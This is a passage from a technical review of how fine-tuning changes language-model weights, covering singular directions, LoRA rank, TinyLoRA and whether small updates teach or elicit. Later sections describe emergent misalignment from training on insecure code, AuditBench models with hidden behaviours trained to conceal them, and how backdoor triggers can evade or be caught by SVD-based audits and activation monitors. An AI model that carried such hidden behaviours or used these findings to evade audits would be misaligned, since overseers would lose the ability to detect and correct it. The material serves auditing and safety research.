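The mean shift captures a change that CKA misses. In the final layers, the inputs' activations seem to have moved a long way together while keeping much of their arrangement, as in the rank-one example. The activations also become much larger there, which may explain part of the jump. A common shift is not evidence of a rank-one update, because an update with many directions can also produce such a shift, and Zhao and colleagues report the size of the weight changes but not their spectra.

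For the earlier layers, the small mean shift and high CKA are fair evidence against a general rewrite, but they could miss changes in the weaker directions, to which CKA gives little weight, or changes at only a few tokens. If fine-tuning moved the vectors of the last 5 tokens of a 250-token input by 10 each, the average vector would move by only 0.2. Laubrock's experiments suggest that such local changes matter, since the altered judgement passed through the few tokens after the text.

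The layers that changed most were also not the best ones to train. OLMo2-7B scored 37.5% on GSM8K with LoRA adapters on only one of the middle fifths of its layers, and 28% with adapters on every layer and a similar number of trainable weights. The 1-billion-weight model scored 13.5% when only the last fifth was trained and 19% when all layers were. Zhao and colleagues also swapped blocks of layers between the base and SFT versions, but the effects were too small to show where the learning happened. In OLMo2-13B, replacing the first or last fifth lowered the MMLU score by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.3.

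Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) also point to the middle layers in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, but their CKA scores compare each layer with its neighbours inside the same model, before any further fine-tuning. A low score means the representation changes quickly from one layer to the next. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, scores were low between layers 8 and 14, whatever text they used.

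They then fine-tuned five chat models on five datasets each. To see which layers mattered, they restored the old weights in five neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much the loss rose. It rose most around the layers with low CKA. The rank correlation between CKA and the loss was between −0.84 and −0.88 for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and between −0.51 and −0.97 across all five models. For the base version of LLaMA-2-7B, which had no chat training, it was only −0.31 to 0.15. So the pattern may not apply to the first round of fine-tuning, which Zhao and colleagues studied.

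Liu and colleagues describe these middle layers as the ones that fine-tuning modifies most, but restoring old weights measures how much the fine-tuned model depends on a change, not how large the change is. This distinction would reconcile their result with that of Zhao and colleagues. The final layers can show the largest differences in activations, partly because changes in every earlier layer also affect them, while smaller changes in the middle layers contribute more to performance on the task.

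Liu and colleagues also report what look like a few high-impact directions. The drops in CKA between neighbouring layers mostly tracked changes in the three leading components of the activations. When the team removed the first component at layer 12 of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat while it answered science questions, 87% of the answers kept their meaning, although most changed in format or wording. In their examples, removing all three made the model explain its reasoning about each option, and removing ten made little further difference.

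But these are directions in the activations of one model, not singular directions of a weight update. The experiment shows that a few strong directions can influence the style and structure of an answer, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning works by adjusting them. Because CKA gives the strongest components so much weight, they would tend to account for drops in CKA either way.

### Whether concentrated updates preserve more

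To test the hypothesis, researchers need to measure both how concentrated the update is and what survives of the base model. Turkoglu and colleagues come closest to doing this. They fully fine-tuned Earth-observation models, which are built for satellite and aerial images, and compared them with general image models such as CLIP and DINOv3. Their aim was to find out whether a model being fine-tuned reuses what it has learned or learns it anew.

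Most of their measurements concern weights. In the general image models, the subspaces of the 32 leading singular directions before and after fine-tuning had an average overlap of about 0.99, where 1 means no change. In the Earth-observation models, the average was about 0.55. The early and middle layers of these models changed most, with an overlap of about 0.51, compared with 0.66 in the last sixth of the network. In the language models, activations diverged most near the end. The patterns may differ because adapting to unfamiliar kinds of images requires more change in the early layers.

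Turkoglu and colleagues ran only one experiment to check whether this overlap reflects the similarity of representations. For five models fine-tuned to detect marine pollution in satellite images, they computed CKA between each model's activations before and after training. CKA correlated with the weight overlap at 0.92. With only five models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.99, so the overlap is a plausible but uncertain substitute for CKA, which can itself miss some changes in representations.

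The same five models allow a comparison between concentration and preservation. These are the figures for their attention matrices:

| Model | Relative size of the update | Effective rank, share of maximum | Overlap of leading directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL4EO-MAE | 0.136 | 32% | 0.930 |
| TerraMind | 0.195 | 46% | 0.890 |
| Prithvi-2 | 0.292 | 56% | 0.786 |
| DOFA | 0.345 | 51% | 0.673 |
| CROMA | 0.452 | 47% | 0.545 |

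Across the five models, larger updates always left less of the leading subspace intact. The concentration of the update predicted this less well. TerraMind and CROMA had updates of nearly the same effective rank, but TerraMind kept far more of its leading subspace. Prithvi-2 had the least concentrated update of the five and still kept more than DOFA or CROMA.

To separate the effect of an update's size from that of its concentration, Turkoglu and colleagues took seven models fine-tuned to recognise crops and replaced each update with random noise of the same size. The noise was much more spread out, with an effective rank of 88% of the maximum in the attention matrices, compared with 61% for the real updates. But the more concentrated real updates changed the leading directions more, leaving an overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.67 for the noise. This makes sense, because most of the noise's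 energy falls where it barely affects these directions, while a strong direction in a real update can turn them a long way.

The claim that fine-tuning adjusts a few high-impact directions and leaves the rest of the representation space alone fits some cases well. When Turkoglu and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv3 to outline objects in ordinary photographs, the updates were only 2% as large as the weights, their effective rank was 5% to 7% of the maximum, and the leading subspaces overlapped by more than 0.99. Training only the singular values, which keeps every direction fixed, scored 81.4, compared with 77.5 for full fine-tuning. On the crop task, the same restriction lowered average accuracy from 83.9% to 65.9%, so the models needed to change their directions for that task.

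The claim that fine-tuning makes a concentrated weight change and leaves the model's representations intact is too strong as a general account. The evidence is better for intact representations than for concentration, since most layers of the SFT language models kept a similar arrangement of inputs, and probes could still read what the base models represented. But none of these studies shows that language models' representations survive because the weight update is concentrated, and the small size of the updates would explain it at least as well. A direct test would add only the leading directions of each update to the base model and compare the activations token by token with those of the fully fine-tuned model. It would then repeat the comparison using the full update, scaled down uniformly to the same size as the leading directions alone.

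## Whether a small update means that little was learned

People often infer from a small or simple weight update that fine-tuning taught the model almost nothing. The argument has three steps:

1. Fine-tuning changes each weight matrix along only a few singular directions.
2. An update with few directions holds little information.
3. If the update holds little information, the ability was already in the base model, and training only elicited it.

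Whether an update has few directions depends on the model and the training. Even when it does, steps 2 and 3 don't automatically follow.

### How much a few directions can hold

Low rank alone doesn't keep the information in an update small. A rank-one update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 8,191 free numbers, and a language model has hundreds of matrices. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a series of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a rank-one LoRA adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million numbers. It also cites research in which networks stored about 2 bits of knowledge per weight. At that rate, the adapter could hold 6 million bits, enough to memorise about 6 million tokens, since language models typically need about 1 bit per token to encode their training text. An adapter may store less per number than those networks, which learned artificial facts over very long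 training runs. Likewise, the RLVR experiments that recovered most of the gain from one direction per matrix don't by themselves show that little was learned, since each of those directions consists of thousands of numbers.

An update can also have many directions but contain almost no information. Adding 0.01 to every diagonal entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix is an update with 4,096 equally strong directions, but anyone who knows the rule can reproduce it from one number. Step 2 therefore needs a different measure, the number of bits it takes to specify the update to someone who already has the base model.

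### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, made this number extremely small. Their method, TinyLoRA, builds on an adapter called LoRA-XS, which takes the r leading singular directions of each base matrix and trains only an r by r table R that recombines them:

ΔW = UΣRVᵀ

Here U and V hold the leading output and input directions, and Σ holds their strengths. TinyLoRA goes further and builds R from fixed random tables P₁ to Pᵤ:

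R = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ

Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which several matrices can share. In the main experiments r is 2, so each matrix's update has a rank of at most 2. Qwen2.5-7B has 196 matrices in its attention and feed-forward layers, so a total of 13 numbers works out to about one for every 15 matrices. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, while the model takes up about 15 gigabytes.

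Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen models on about 8,500 difficult mathematics problems. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests.

| Model | No training | 13 or 16 numbers | 196 or 252 numbers | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 | 45.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 55.2 |

In the larger model, 13 numbers produced about two thirds of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion weights, and 196 numbers produced 87% of it.

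The paper's best-known result, on GSM8K, is harder to interpret. According to the text, training 13 numbers raised the 7-billion-weight model's accuracy from 76% to 91%. But the results table, which takes its baselines from another paper, lists 88.2% before training and 91.8% after. The gain is either about 15 points or less than 4. Different prompts or scoring rules might explain the discrepancy, in which case some of the 15 points could come from learning to present answers in the expected form.

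The 208 bits are an upper limit on the information in the update, given the base model and the fixed parts of the method. This limit is much stronger evidence for step 2 than any spectrum. It also supports a version of step 3, because 208 bits are too few to encode much mathematics, so nearly everything the trained model uses to solve these problems must come from the base model. But a small update can still add new information. For example, 208 bits can hold six arbitrary ten-digit phone numbers, which no base model could already contain.

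Morris and colleagues suggest that the base model already has the knowledge and that only its style has to change, perhaps towards longer solutions. Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) had similarly proposed in *Tina* that LoRA succeeds in reinforcement learning because it quickly adapts the format of the model's reasoning and leaves its knowledge largely intact. For about $9, they raised a 1.5-billion-weight model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 7 to 13 problems out of 30. Their starting model had already learned from the answers of a stronger reasoning model, which makes this explanation plausible in their case. It remains a hypothesis in both papers. Cai and colleagues' experiment is more direct evidence, because a base model given the first 20 tokens of an answer came close to the trained model's accuracy.

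Morris and colleagues found that larger Qwen models needed fewer trained numbers to reach 95% of the performance of full fine-tuning. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models for the same performance. With 100 trained numbers, a 3-billion-weight Llama model reached 60% on GSM8K, while its Qwen counterpart reached 74%. This may be because Qwen was pre-trained on similar problems. All of the tests were in mathematics, so the results may not apply to other subjects.

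### How much a reward can teach

Thinking Machines offers a theoretical reason to expect small updates from reinforcement learning. In the simplest policy-gradient algorithms, the weight change from one answer is

G = S × A

where S is the direction in weight space that makes the answer more probable, and A is the advantage, which measures how much better the answer scored than expected. S depends only on the model and the answer it wrote. Everything that G reveals about the reward function R, which defines the task, must therefore come through the single number A:

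I(G; R) ≤ H(A)

The information that the weight change carries about the reward function, given the training so far, is at most the entropy of the advantage. If the checker only marks answers right or wrong, this is about 1 bit per answer. In one experiment, Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, which could supply at most 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 LoRA adapter has almost ten times that many parameters. As the argument predicts, rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics. These tests used Llama-3.1-8B because the Qwen models' mathematical pre-training makes it harder to tell what they learn from reinforcement learning.

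The actual amount can be far below this limit. TinyLoRA's training on GSM8K used about 90,000 answers, so the rewards could supply at most 90,000 bits, but an adapter with 13 numbers could retain no more than 208. Rewards also supply less information when success is rare. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, each attempt yields about 0.011 bits on average, so all 1,000 supply only about 11 bits. A model that never succeeds learns nothing from the rewards. The number of bits therefore doesn't measure how difficult the search was.

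Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) provides information with every token. In Thinking Machines' supervised experiments, low-rank adapters fell behind as if they had run out of capacity, and those with a higher rank r did so after more steps. Morris and colleagues found an even larger contrast between SFT and reinforcement learning on GSM8K. With 13 numbers, SFT reached 83% and reinforcement learning 91%, and with 120 numbers they reached 84% and 95%. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same performance. Morris and colleagues suggest that an example answer doesn't mark which of its features matter, so the model has to absorb the incidental details as well.

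But reinforcement learning also differs from SFT in that the model writes its own answers. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) first trained a teacher with reinforcement learning, using Qwen3.5-4B and a rank-64 LoRA adapter. They then trained a student with a TinyLoRA adapter by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes answers and learns from the teacher's probabilities for them. In mathematics, the student earned about 10% more reward during training than a TinyLoRA model that learned from rewards directly. The teacher's probabilities provide far more information per answer than a right-or-wrong mark, so the small amount of information in rewards isn't the only reason tiny adapters work, and training on the model's own answers may matter more.

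### Short updates and guaranteed accuracy

The main purpose of this student was to prove something about accuracy on new problems. There are at most 2^C different updates that take C bits to describe, so when C is small and there are many training problems, it is unlikely that one of these updates would fit the training problems well only by chance. For tasks marked right or wrong, Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

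true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) · √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

where m is the number of training problems and n the number of answers per problem. Suppose an update takes 6,000 bits, and there are 450,000 problems with 64 answers each. With δ = 0.05, the guaranteed accuracy is 7.7 points below the measured accuracy. An update of 3 million 16-bit numbers would have a penalty of more than 600 points, so the guarantee would be worthless.

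To shorten the update further, Zhu and colleagues rounded each of the student's numbers to one of five values. The result was on average 14,796 times more compressible than the teacher and kept 84% to 97% of its accuracy. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's and 6 to 11 points below the student's.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that training gave the model new capabilities that generalise beyond the training data. The bound supports the claim that they generalise, because it rules out memorised training problems as the explanation. But it can't show that the capabilities were new, since an ability the model already had, and that training only brought out, would generalise too. Some of the gain may also come from learning the required format, since a general-knowledge answer counted only if the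 model put it in a box, and a database query only if it was inside specified tags.

The bound also depends only on the length of the final update. In a case like the example, that length is about 6,000 bits, which doesn't include the teacher with a much larger adapter or the two rounds of training used to find the update. A short update therefore isn't evidence that a short search would have found it.

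### Measuring what training adds

A direct way to separate elicitation from teaching is to measure how much a model has to absorb from its training examples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define such a measure for SFT:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test

The first term adds up the model's loss on each of n training examples just before it learns from that example. L_test is the final model's average loss on new examples. Measured in bits, a loss is the length of the message needed to send the correct answer to someone who has the same model. The excess description length, or EDL, is therefore the number of bits needed to send the training answers as the model learns, minus the number needed on average to send the answers to n new examples using the final model.

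For example, a model starts by guessing among four equally likely answers, so its loss is 2 bits per question. After 1,000 training examples, its loss on new questions is 0.1 bits. If the loss stayed at 2 bits for the first 10 examples and then fell to 0.1, the EDL is 10 × 1.9, or 19 bits. If it stayed at 2 bits for the first 600, the EDL is 1,140 bits. Accuracy before and after training is the same in both cases, but the model had to absorb 60 times as much information in the second.

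Donoway and colleagues associate elicitation with a small total EDL and an EDL per example that falls steadily as the training set grows. When training teaches a skill, the EDL per example can rise at first, because a model may need to see many components of the skill before it can generalise. If the training answers are random, the expected EDL is zero, however well the model memorises them.

Another experiment in the paper changed the base model and kept the target task the same. First teaching the model multiplication in a different notation reduced the information needed for the target task by a factor of 10 to 100 and changed the learning curve from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern. This is good evidence that EDL depends on what the model already knows.

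However, a small EDL doesn't prove that the model already had an ability. A few examples can teach a model to end every answer with an invented word it has never seen. Learning an output format also produces quick, easy gains that can hide slower learning, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer. EDL also depends on the optimizer and learning rate, and it would need further development before it could be applied to reinforcement learning.

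The paper overstates how much a single example can teach. It claims that the mutual information between a yes-or-no label and the rule behind the data can far exceed the label's entropy. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable, so the label provides at most 1 bit about the rule on average. A surprising label can rule out many rules at once, but surprising labels are rare by definition.

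### Short relative to which model?

The multiplication experiment illustrates a general problem with step 3. The length of an update depends on its starting point. The TinyLoRA update is 26 bytes long when measured from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A description that started from random weights would also have to include everything the model learned in pre-training and instruction tuning. A description that started from the fine-tuned model would be zero bits long, even though that model has learned mathematics.

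A small update therefore means that the model did most of its learning before fine-tuning, not that it learned little. If developers add more mathematics to pre-training, fine-tuning may need a smaller update to reach the same score. This is probably part of why Qwen needed fewer numbers in its update than Llama.

"Already in the base model" can mean either that the information is there or that the model can use it. For example, a model's weights could contain a skill that only a 128-bit key unlocks. An update containing the key would be 16 bytes, but nobody could find the key by guessing or by sampling the model's answers. Before the update, the model would have almost all the information but in practice couldn't do the task.

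Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define elicitation by what the model can practically reach. They start from a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the base model. If p₀(y|x) is the base model's probability of answer y to prompt x, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible new distribution is

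q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. They call this a free-energy account because the same formula describes how physical systems distribute themselves among states of different energy. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends on its reward. SFT fits the same formula if the example answers define the reward.

A modest change in β can have a sudden effect. Suppose the base model gives the correct answer with probability 0.1%, and only correct answers earn a reward of 1. With β = 0.2, the best distribution gives the correct answer 13% of the time. With β = 0.1, it does so 96% of the time. On a benchmark, this would look like a new skill, although the base model already gave the correct answer about once in 1,000 attempts.

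Li and Liu call the behaviours that a model can produce within a realistic budget its accessible support. They distinguish four cases:

- The base model produces the behaviour regularly, and training makes it more reliable.
- The behaviour is rare but appears if researchers draw enough samples, and training makes it common.
- Ordinary sampling almost never completes the necessary chain of steps, so training needs help from search, tools or feedback on intermediate steps.
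- The base model can't produce the behaviour at all without new information or a different learning process.

Fine-tuning elicits a behaviour when the model already produced it, even if rarely, and now does so more often. It creates a behaviour when the model could not reach it before. By this definition, supplying the 128-bit key would create a capability, even though the update is tiny. SFT can also create capabilities if its examples contain solutions that the base model would practically never find.

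The account suggests a practical test: sample the base model many times and check whether it ever succeeds. The result depends on how many samples are drawn. A behaviour that appears once in 50,000 samples would probably be missed in 100 samples and mistaken for something new, but a million samples would almost certainly reveal it. Li and Liu acknowledge this and present their account as a diagnostic idea without a unique way to measure it. Their position paper reports no experiments.

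The formula also fits some reinforcement learning runs poorly. Morris and colleagues used no penalty on GSM8K and a β of 0.001 on the harder problems. With a reward difference of 1, that β multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 10^434, so the penalty barely limits what training could achieve. Sampling limits it instead, because an algorithm can't reward an answer that the model never writes.

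### A small update with broad effects

An update that holds little information can still change behaviour far beyond the training task. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 answers to ordinary programming requests, with undisclosed security flaws in the code. They then asked eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, and another model judged 800 responses for each LoRA rank.

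| LoRA rank | Misaligned, all responses | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

The adapter with the fewest directions caused the most misbehaviour outside programming, and it was among the worst at learning the training task. In a separate comparison on the same data, the fully fine-tuned model gave misaligned responses 0.3% of the time, compared with 3.4% for the model trained using LoRA with r = 32.

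Drake and Eberstadt explain this with a "persona" that the model had before fine-tuning. To find it, they subtracted the average activations during aligned responses from those during misaligned ones. The result is a direction in the model's activations, not a singular direction of a weight matrix. They argue that a low-rank adapter can't easily build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so it strengthens the existing persona, which makes such code more likely but also affects other answers. An adapter with more directions can learn only the narrow task.

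The activations changed as this account predicts. The cosine between the overall change in activations and the persona direction fell from 0.17 at r = 1 to 0.05 at r = 64, and was −0.10 after full fine-tuning. But a cosine of 0.17 means only about 3% of the squared change lay along the persona direction. In a more direct test, the researchers removed this direction from the activations during training with r = 32. The model then gave misaligned answers in 2.0% of coherent prose responses, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction. This suggests that the persona contributes to the effect, although they trained only one model for each condition.

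One of their results fits the account less well. Before training, moving the activations towards the persona lowered the loss on insecure code, as a shortcut should. It also lowered the loss on secure code, about 70% as steeply, yet LoRA training on secure code didn't move the model towards the persona. So the fact that a change lowers the loss isn't enough to explain why training makes that change.

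The pattern across ranks also depends on the model. In the 7- and 14-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank, with no peak at r = 1. In the 7-billion-weight version, moving towards the persona did not clearly reduce loss on insecure code. Google's Gemma-2-27B learned to write more insecure code but showed only a borderline increase in misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt cite earlier research in which full fine-tuning on insecure code did misalign GPT-4o. They suggest that insecure code may be closer to general misalignment in GPT-4o's representations, but they can't measure this.

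Other explanations are possible even for the 32-billion-weight model. There was only one training run per rank, and results varied considerably between runs. At r = 32, one run produced a single misaligned response among 251 coherent prose answers. Chance could therefore explain some of the differences between neighbouring ranks, though it is less likely to explain the fall from 10.4% to 1.3%.

The effective learning rate may also have differed between ranks. Thinking Machines showed that dividing LoRA's update by the rank, r, makes early training proceed at the same speed for every rank. Drake and Eberstadt used a variant that divides by √r. Unless they adjusted for this, the first steps at r = 64 would be about eight times as large as at r = 1, and the higher-rank adapters may have got further with the programming task. Misalignment stayed low when they varied the learning rate and the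 size of the update in full fine-tuning, but this doesn't settle the comparison between ranks.

Earlier researchers had proposed that fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training and moves it back towards its original, unaligned state. Drake and Eberstadt found that all their fine-tuned chat models moved about equally far in that direction, including those trained on secure code. Erosion alone therefore can't explain why only some became misaligned. Another proposal is that training reaches general misalignment more easily than a narrow bad habit. This is compatible with the persona account, but by itself it doesn't explain why the LoRA rank should matter.

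Broad misalignment doesn't require a low-rank update either. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the same model on bad medical advice, about 22% of its responses to the unrelated questions were misaligned. They then truncated the update to its leading singular directions. The more directions they kept, the more of the misalignment returned, so in this case the broad effect depended on many directions.

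## Whether singular directions correspond to separate learned behaviours

An auditor of a fine-tuned model may have its weights and the base model's but not the training data. The auditor also may not know which prompts to try, since a hidden behaviour might appear only after a secret phrase. The SVD of the weight update ΔW requires neither data nor prompts. If each learned behaviour had its own singular direction, the SVD would list the behaviours in order of strength, and the auditor could examine or remove them one at a time.

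Concentration alone wouldn't make this possible. An update can have very few directions, each of which contributes to several behaviours.

### Models with hidden quirks

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models for testing auditing methods. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and has learned not to admit it. Half learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from example conversations.

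In exploratory work, other researchers computed the SVD of these models' LoRA updates. In an adapter they examined closely, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2. They hypothesised that the strongest component of each update encodes the hidden behaviour, while weaker components encode the effect of training the model not to admit it. When they kept only the strongest component, an AI investigator identified the behaviour in 85% to 98% of attempts for models trained on documents, but only 18% to 38% for those trained on conversations.

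The researchers call their hypothesis speculative. They see no strong theoretical reason why training should put separate behaviours into separate components, and they say their results are consistent with the hypothesis but don't confirm it. They also tested a model whose developers had trained it to exploit 52 biases. With only the strongest component, they found none of the biases, and with the top two or three, they found three of them.

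The way Sheshadri and colleagues built the models is another reason for caution. They trained one adapter to instil the behaviour, froze it, trained a second adapter against confessing, and added the two together:

ΔW = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

Any separation in the SVD could come from this two-stage design, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't have. The second adapter's training data also included examples of the hidden behaviour, so even perfectly separating the two adapters wouldn't separate the behaviour from its concealment.

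The models trained on documents are also easy to audit without access to the weights. The investigator used by Sheshadri and colleagues identified the behaviour in 83% to 87% of attempts on these models, using a tool that generated many varied text prompts. The two experiments used different investigator models, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but a high success rate doesn't show that the strongest component is special. A stable rank near 1 doesn't show this either, since it is common in LoRA adapters.

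### How the SVD mixes behaviours

Suppose fine-tuning teaches two behaviours of equal strength, each with a symmetric rank-one update:

ΔW = aaᵀ + bbᵀ

Here a and b are vectors of length 1, 60 degrees apart. The SVD of this update is

ΔW = 1.5 ppᵀ + 0.5 qqᵀ, where p = (a + b)/√3 and q = a − b

The top direction p is 30 degrees from both a and b, so the first component mixes the two behaviours equally. The second direction is their difference. Neither component corresponds to a single behaviour, although the update contains exactly two. The result depends on the angle between the behaviours and on their relative strength:

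| Strengths of a and b | Angle between them | Singular values | Stable rank | Top direction's angle to a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 60° | 1.5 and 0.5 | 1.11 | 30° and 30° |
| 2 and 0.5 | 60° | 2.15 and 0.35 | 1.03 | 7° and 53° |
| 1 and 1 | 90° | 1 and 1 | 2 | not determined |
| 2 and 0.5 | 90° | 2 and 0.5 | 1.06 | 0° and 90° |

The SVD always produces perpendicular directions ordered by strength, whatever the model has learned. It recovers the two behaviours exactly only in the last row, where they are perpendicular and differ in strength. In the second row, the first singular direction is close to the stronger behaviour, but the second is 37 degrees away from the weaker one. For updates that aren't symmetric, exact recovery requires the behaviours' input directions to be perpendicular to each other, and the same for their output directions.

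The first row also shows why a low stable rank is weak evidence for one dominant behaviour. The top component holds 90% of the energy, but the two behaviours are equally strong. Keeping only that component would leave both almost intact, since the update's response to input a, measured along a, would fall only from 1.25 to 1.125, and the same would happen for b.

Two behaviours can share one singular direction. Suppose two secret phrases have perpendicular input directions v₁ and v₂ but trigger the same response u. Their combined update is u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, which has rank one, so an auditor who counted singular directions would find one backdoor instead of two.

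Reading the adapter's own r channels instead of its singular directions doesn't help identify separate learned behaviours. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* that BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA) for any invertible r by r matrix M, so the same update has infinitely many sets of channels. With r = 1, only the scale and sign can vary, but then a single direction has to represent everything learned in fine-tuning.

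In the third row of the table, the singular values are equal, so any two perpendicular directions in the plane are a valid answer. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Spectral Rank Certification for Foundation Model Adapters*, recommend testing neighbouring components together when their strengths differ by less than about 10%. They also compared 26 public adapters with shuffled versions. The median matrix had one component stronger than the shuffling would explain, but it took three components to capture 95% of the energy. Such a test can show that a component is probably not noise, but not what the component does. Its results also depend on the assumed noise. A test calibrated on uniform random noise found false components in 9% of matrices of such noise, but in 98% of matrices where the noise was stronger in some rows than in others.

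Single directions sometimes look meaningful. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) shows directions that respond to the word "Wait", to single-letter variables in mathematics or to position numbers in the names of molecules, although the paper describes these examples as cherry-picked. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) finds that, leaving aside one backdoor task, the vectors that LoRA adapters add to a model's activations are nearly parallel whether the text comes from the training data or describes the battle of Trafalgar. So one output direction may be enough when training teaches one behaviour, but this doesn't show whether two behaviours would get separate directions.

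### Shortcuts in the weaker directions

*Shortcuts in the Tail* reports that the order of the singular directions can separate a useful skill from reliance on a shortcut, a cue that often goes with the right answer in the training data but isn't a good reason for it. In CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, mentions of identity groups tend to occur in comments labelled toxic, so a model may learn to treat the mention itself as toxic. The paper's other three tests involve comparing two texts, and the shortcut is the number of words they share.

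The researchers fully fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on each task, using three random seeds. They removed the weakest directions of each update and measured the group gap, which is accuracy on the majority groups minus accuracy on the minority groups. The table shows how much the gap shrank and, in brackets, the share of directions they kept.

| Test | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-7B |
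|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 68% (20%) | 42% (20%) | 60% (5%) |
| MNLI | 41% (5%) | 23% (10%) | 45% (5%) |
| FEVER | 42% (20%) | 34% (15%) | 44% (10%) |
| QQP | 45% (5%) | 45% (5%) | 38% (5%) |

Accuracy fell by less than two points in every case. The abstract describes up to a fivefold reduction, but the largest reduction here is 68%, or about threefold.

To choose the cut-off, the researchers tried keeping between 90% and 5% of the directions. They picked the share that reduced the gap most while lowering accuracy by less than two points on validation data with balanced groups. This choice requires group labels, although the paper presents the method as label-free. They also seem to have reported the results on the same data, which would make the reductions look somewhat larger than they would be on new data.

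The order of the directions mattered in their controls. When they kept the weakest directions instead of the strongest, accuracy collapsed faster than the gap shrank. Keeping random directions gave results between those two. LoRA models with ranks from 16 to 256 had larger gaps than the truncated models at similar accuracy.

But these controls don't show whether the reductions come from the choice of directions or from the smaller size of the truncated update. Because the energy was widely spread in the measured matrices, the discarded 80% to 95% of directions must have held at least about 30% of it. Removing that much moves the model back towards the base model, which may rely less on the shortcut. The paper acknowledges that each reduction may combine selective removal with a partial return to the base model. A comparison with a uniformly shrunken update, like Altaf's, would help distinguish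 the two.

Shortcuts don't always end up in the tail. In another experiment, the researchers added a marker to every negative film review in the training data. The fine-tuned model relied on the marker so heavily that its accuracy on balanced data was 51%, compared with about 88% for the base model. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, keeping only the top 20% of directions reduced the gap by just 24%, so the leading directions preserved most of the shortcut. The researchers treat this as an expected exception, because the marker was the only thing left for the model to learn. But the singular values looked almost the same as for the other four datasets, so an auditor couldn't have recognised the exception from the spectrum.

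### Monitoring activations along singular directions

Singular directions can also help monitor a model while it runs. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, take the 20 leading output directions of the updates to two matrices in each layer. They record the range of cosines between each direction and the model's activations during ordinary conversations, then flag any input that produces a cosine outside the range for that direction.

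Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on nine kinds of backdoored models, trained with LoRA, full fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In eight of them, the monitor flagged at least 93% of the completions with a trigger. It flagged 67% in the ninth, which they attribute to trigger words that were common in ordinary conversations. False alarms stayed below 1%. In three models trained to forget a topic, the monitor flagged 36% to 95% of completions about that topic.

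One comparison supports taking directions from the update rather than from the whole fine-tuned matrix. In five models backdoored through reinforcement learning, the update's directions detected at least 99% of triggered completions. The whole matrix's directions detected all of them in two models but only 7% to 45% in the other three, even with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. The update's directions therefore carry information about fine-tuning that the matrix's leading directions can miss. An unusual input may stand out along many directions, so a comparison with random ones would show how much the detection depends on choosing directions by SVD.

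Detection can work well without one direction per behaviour. In a 7-billion-weight Llama model, the monitor tracks more than 1,000 directions, and any of them can raise the alarm. In one model, a direction that cleanly separated prompts with and without the trigger was only the 12th strongest in its matrix, so an auditor who kept just the strongest would have discarded it.

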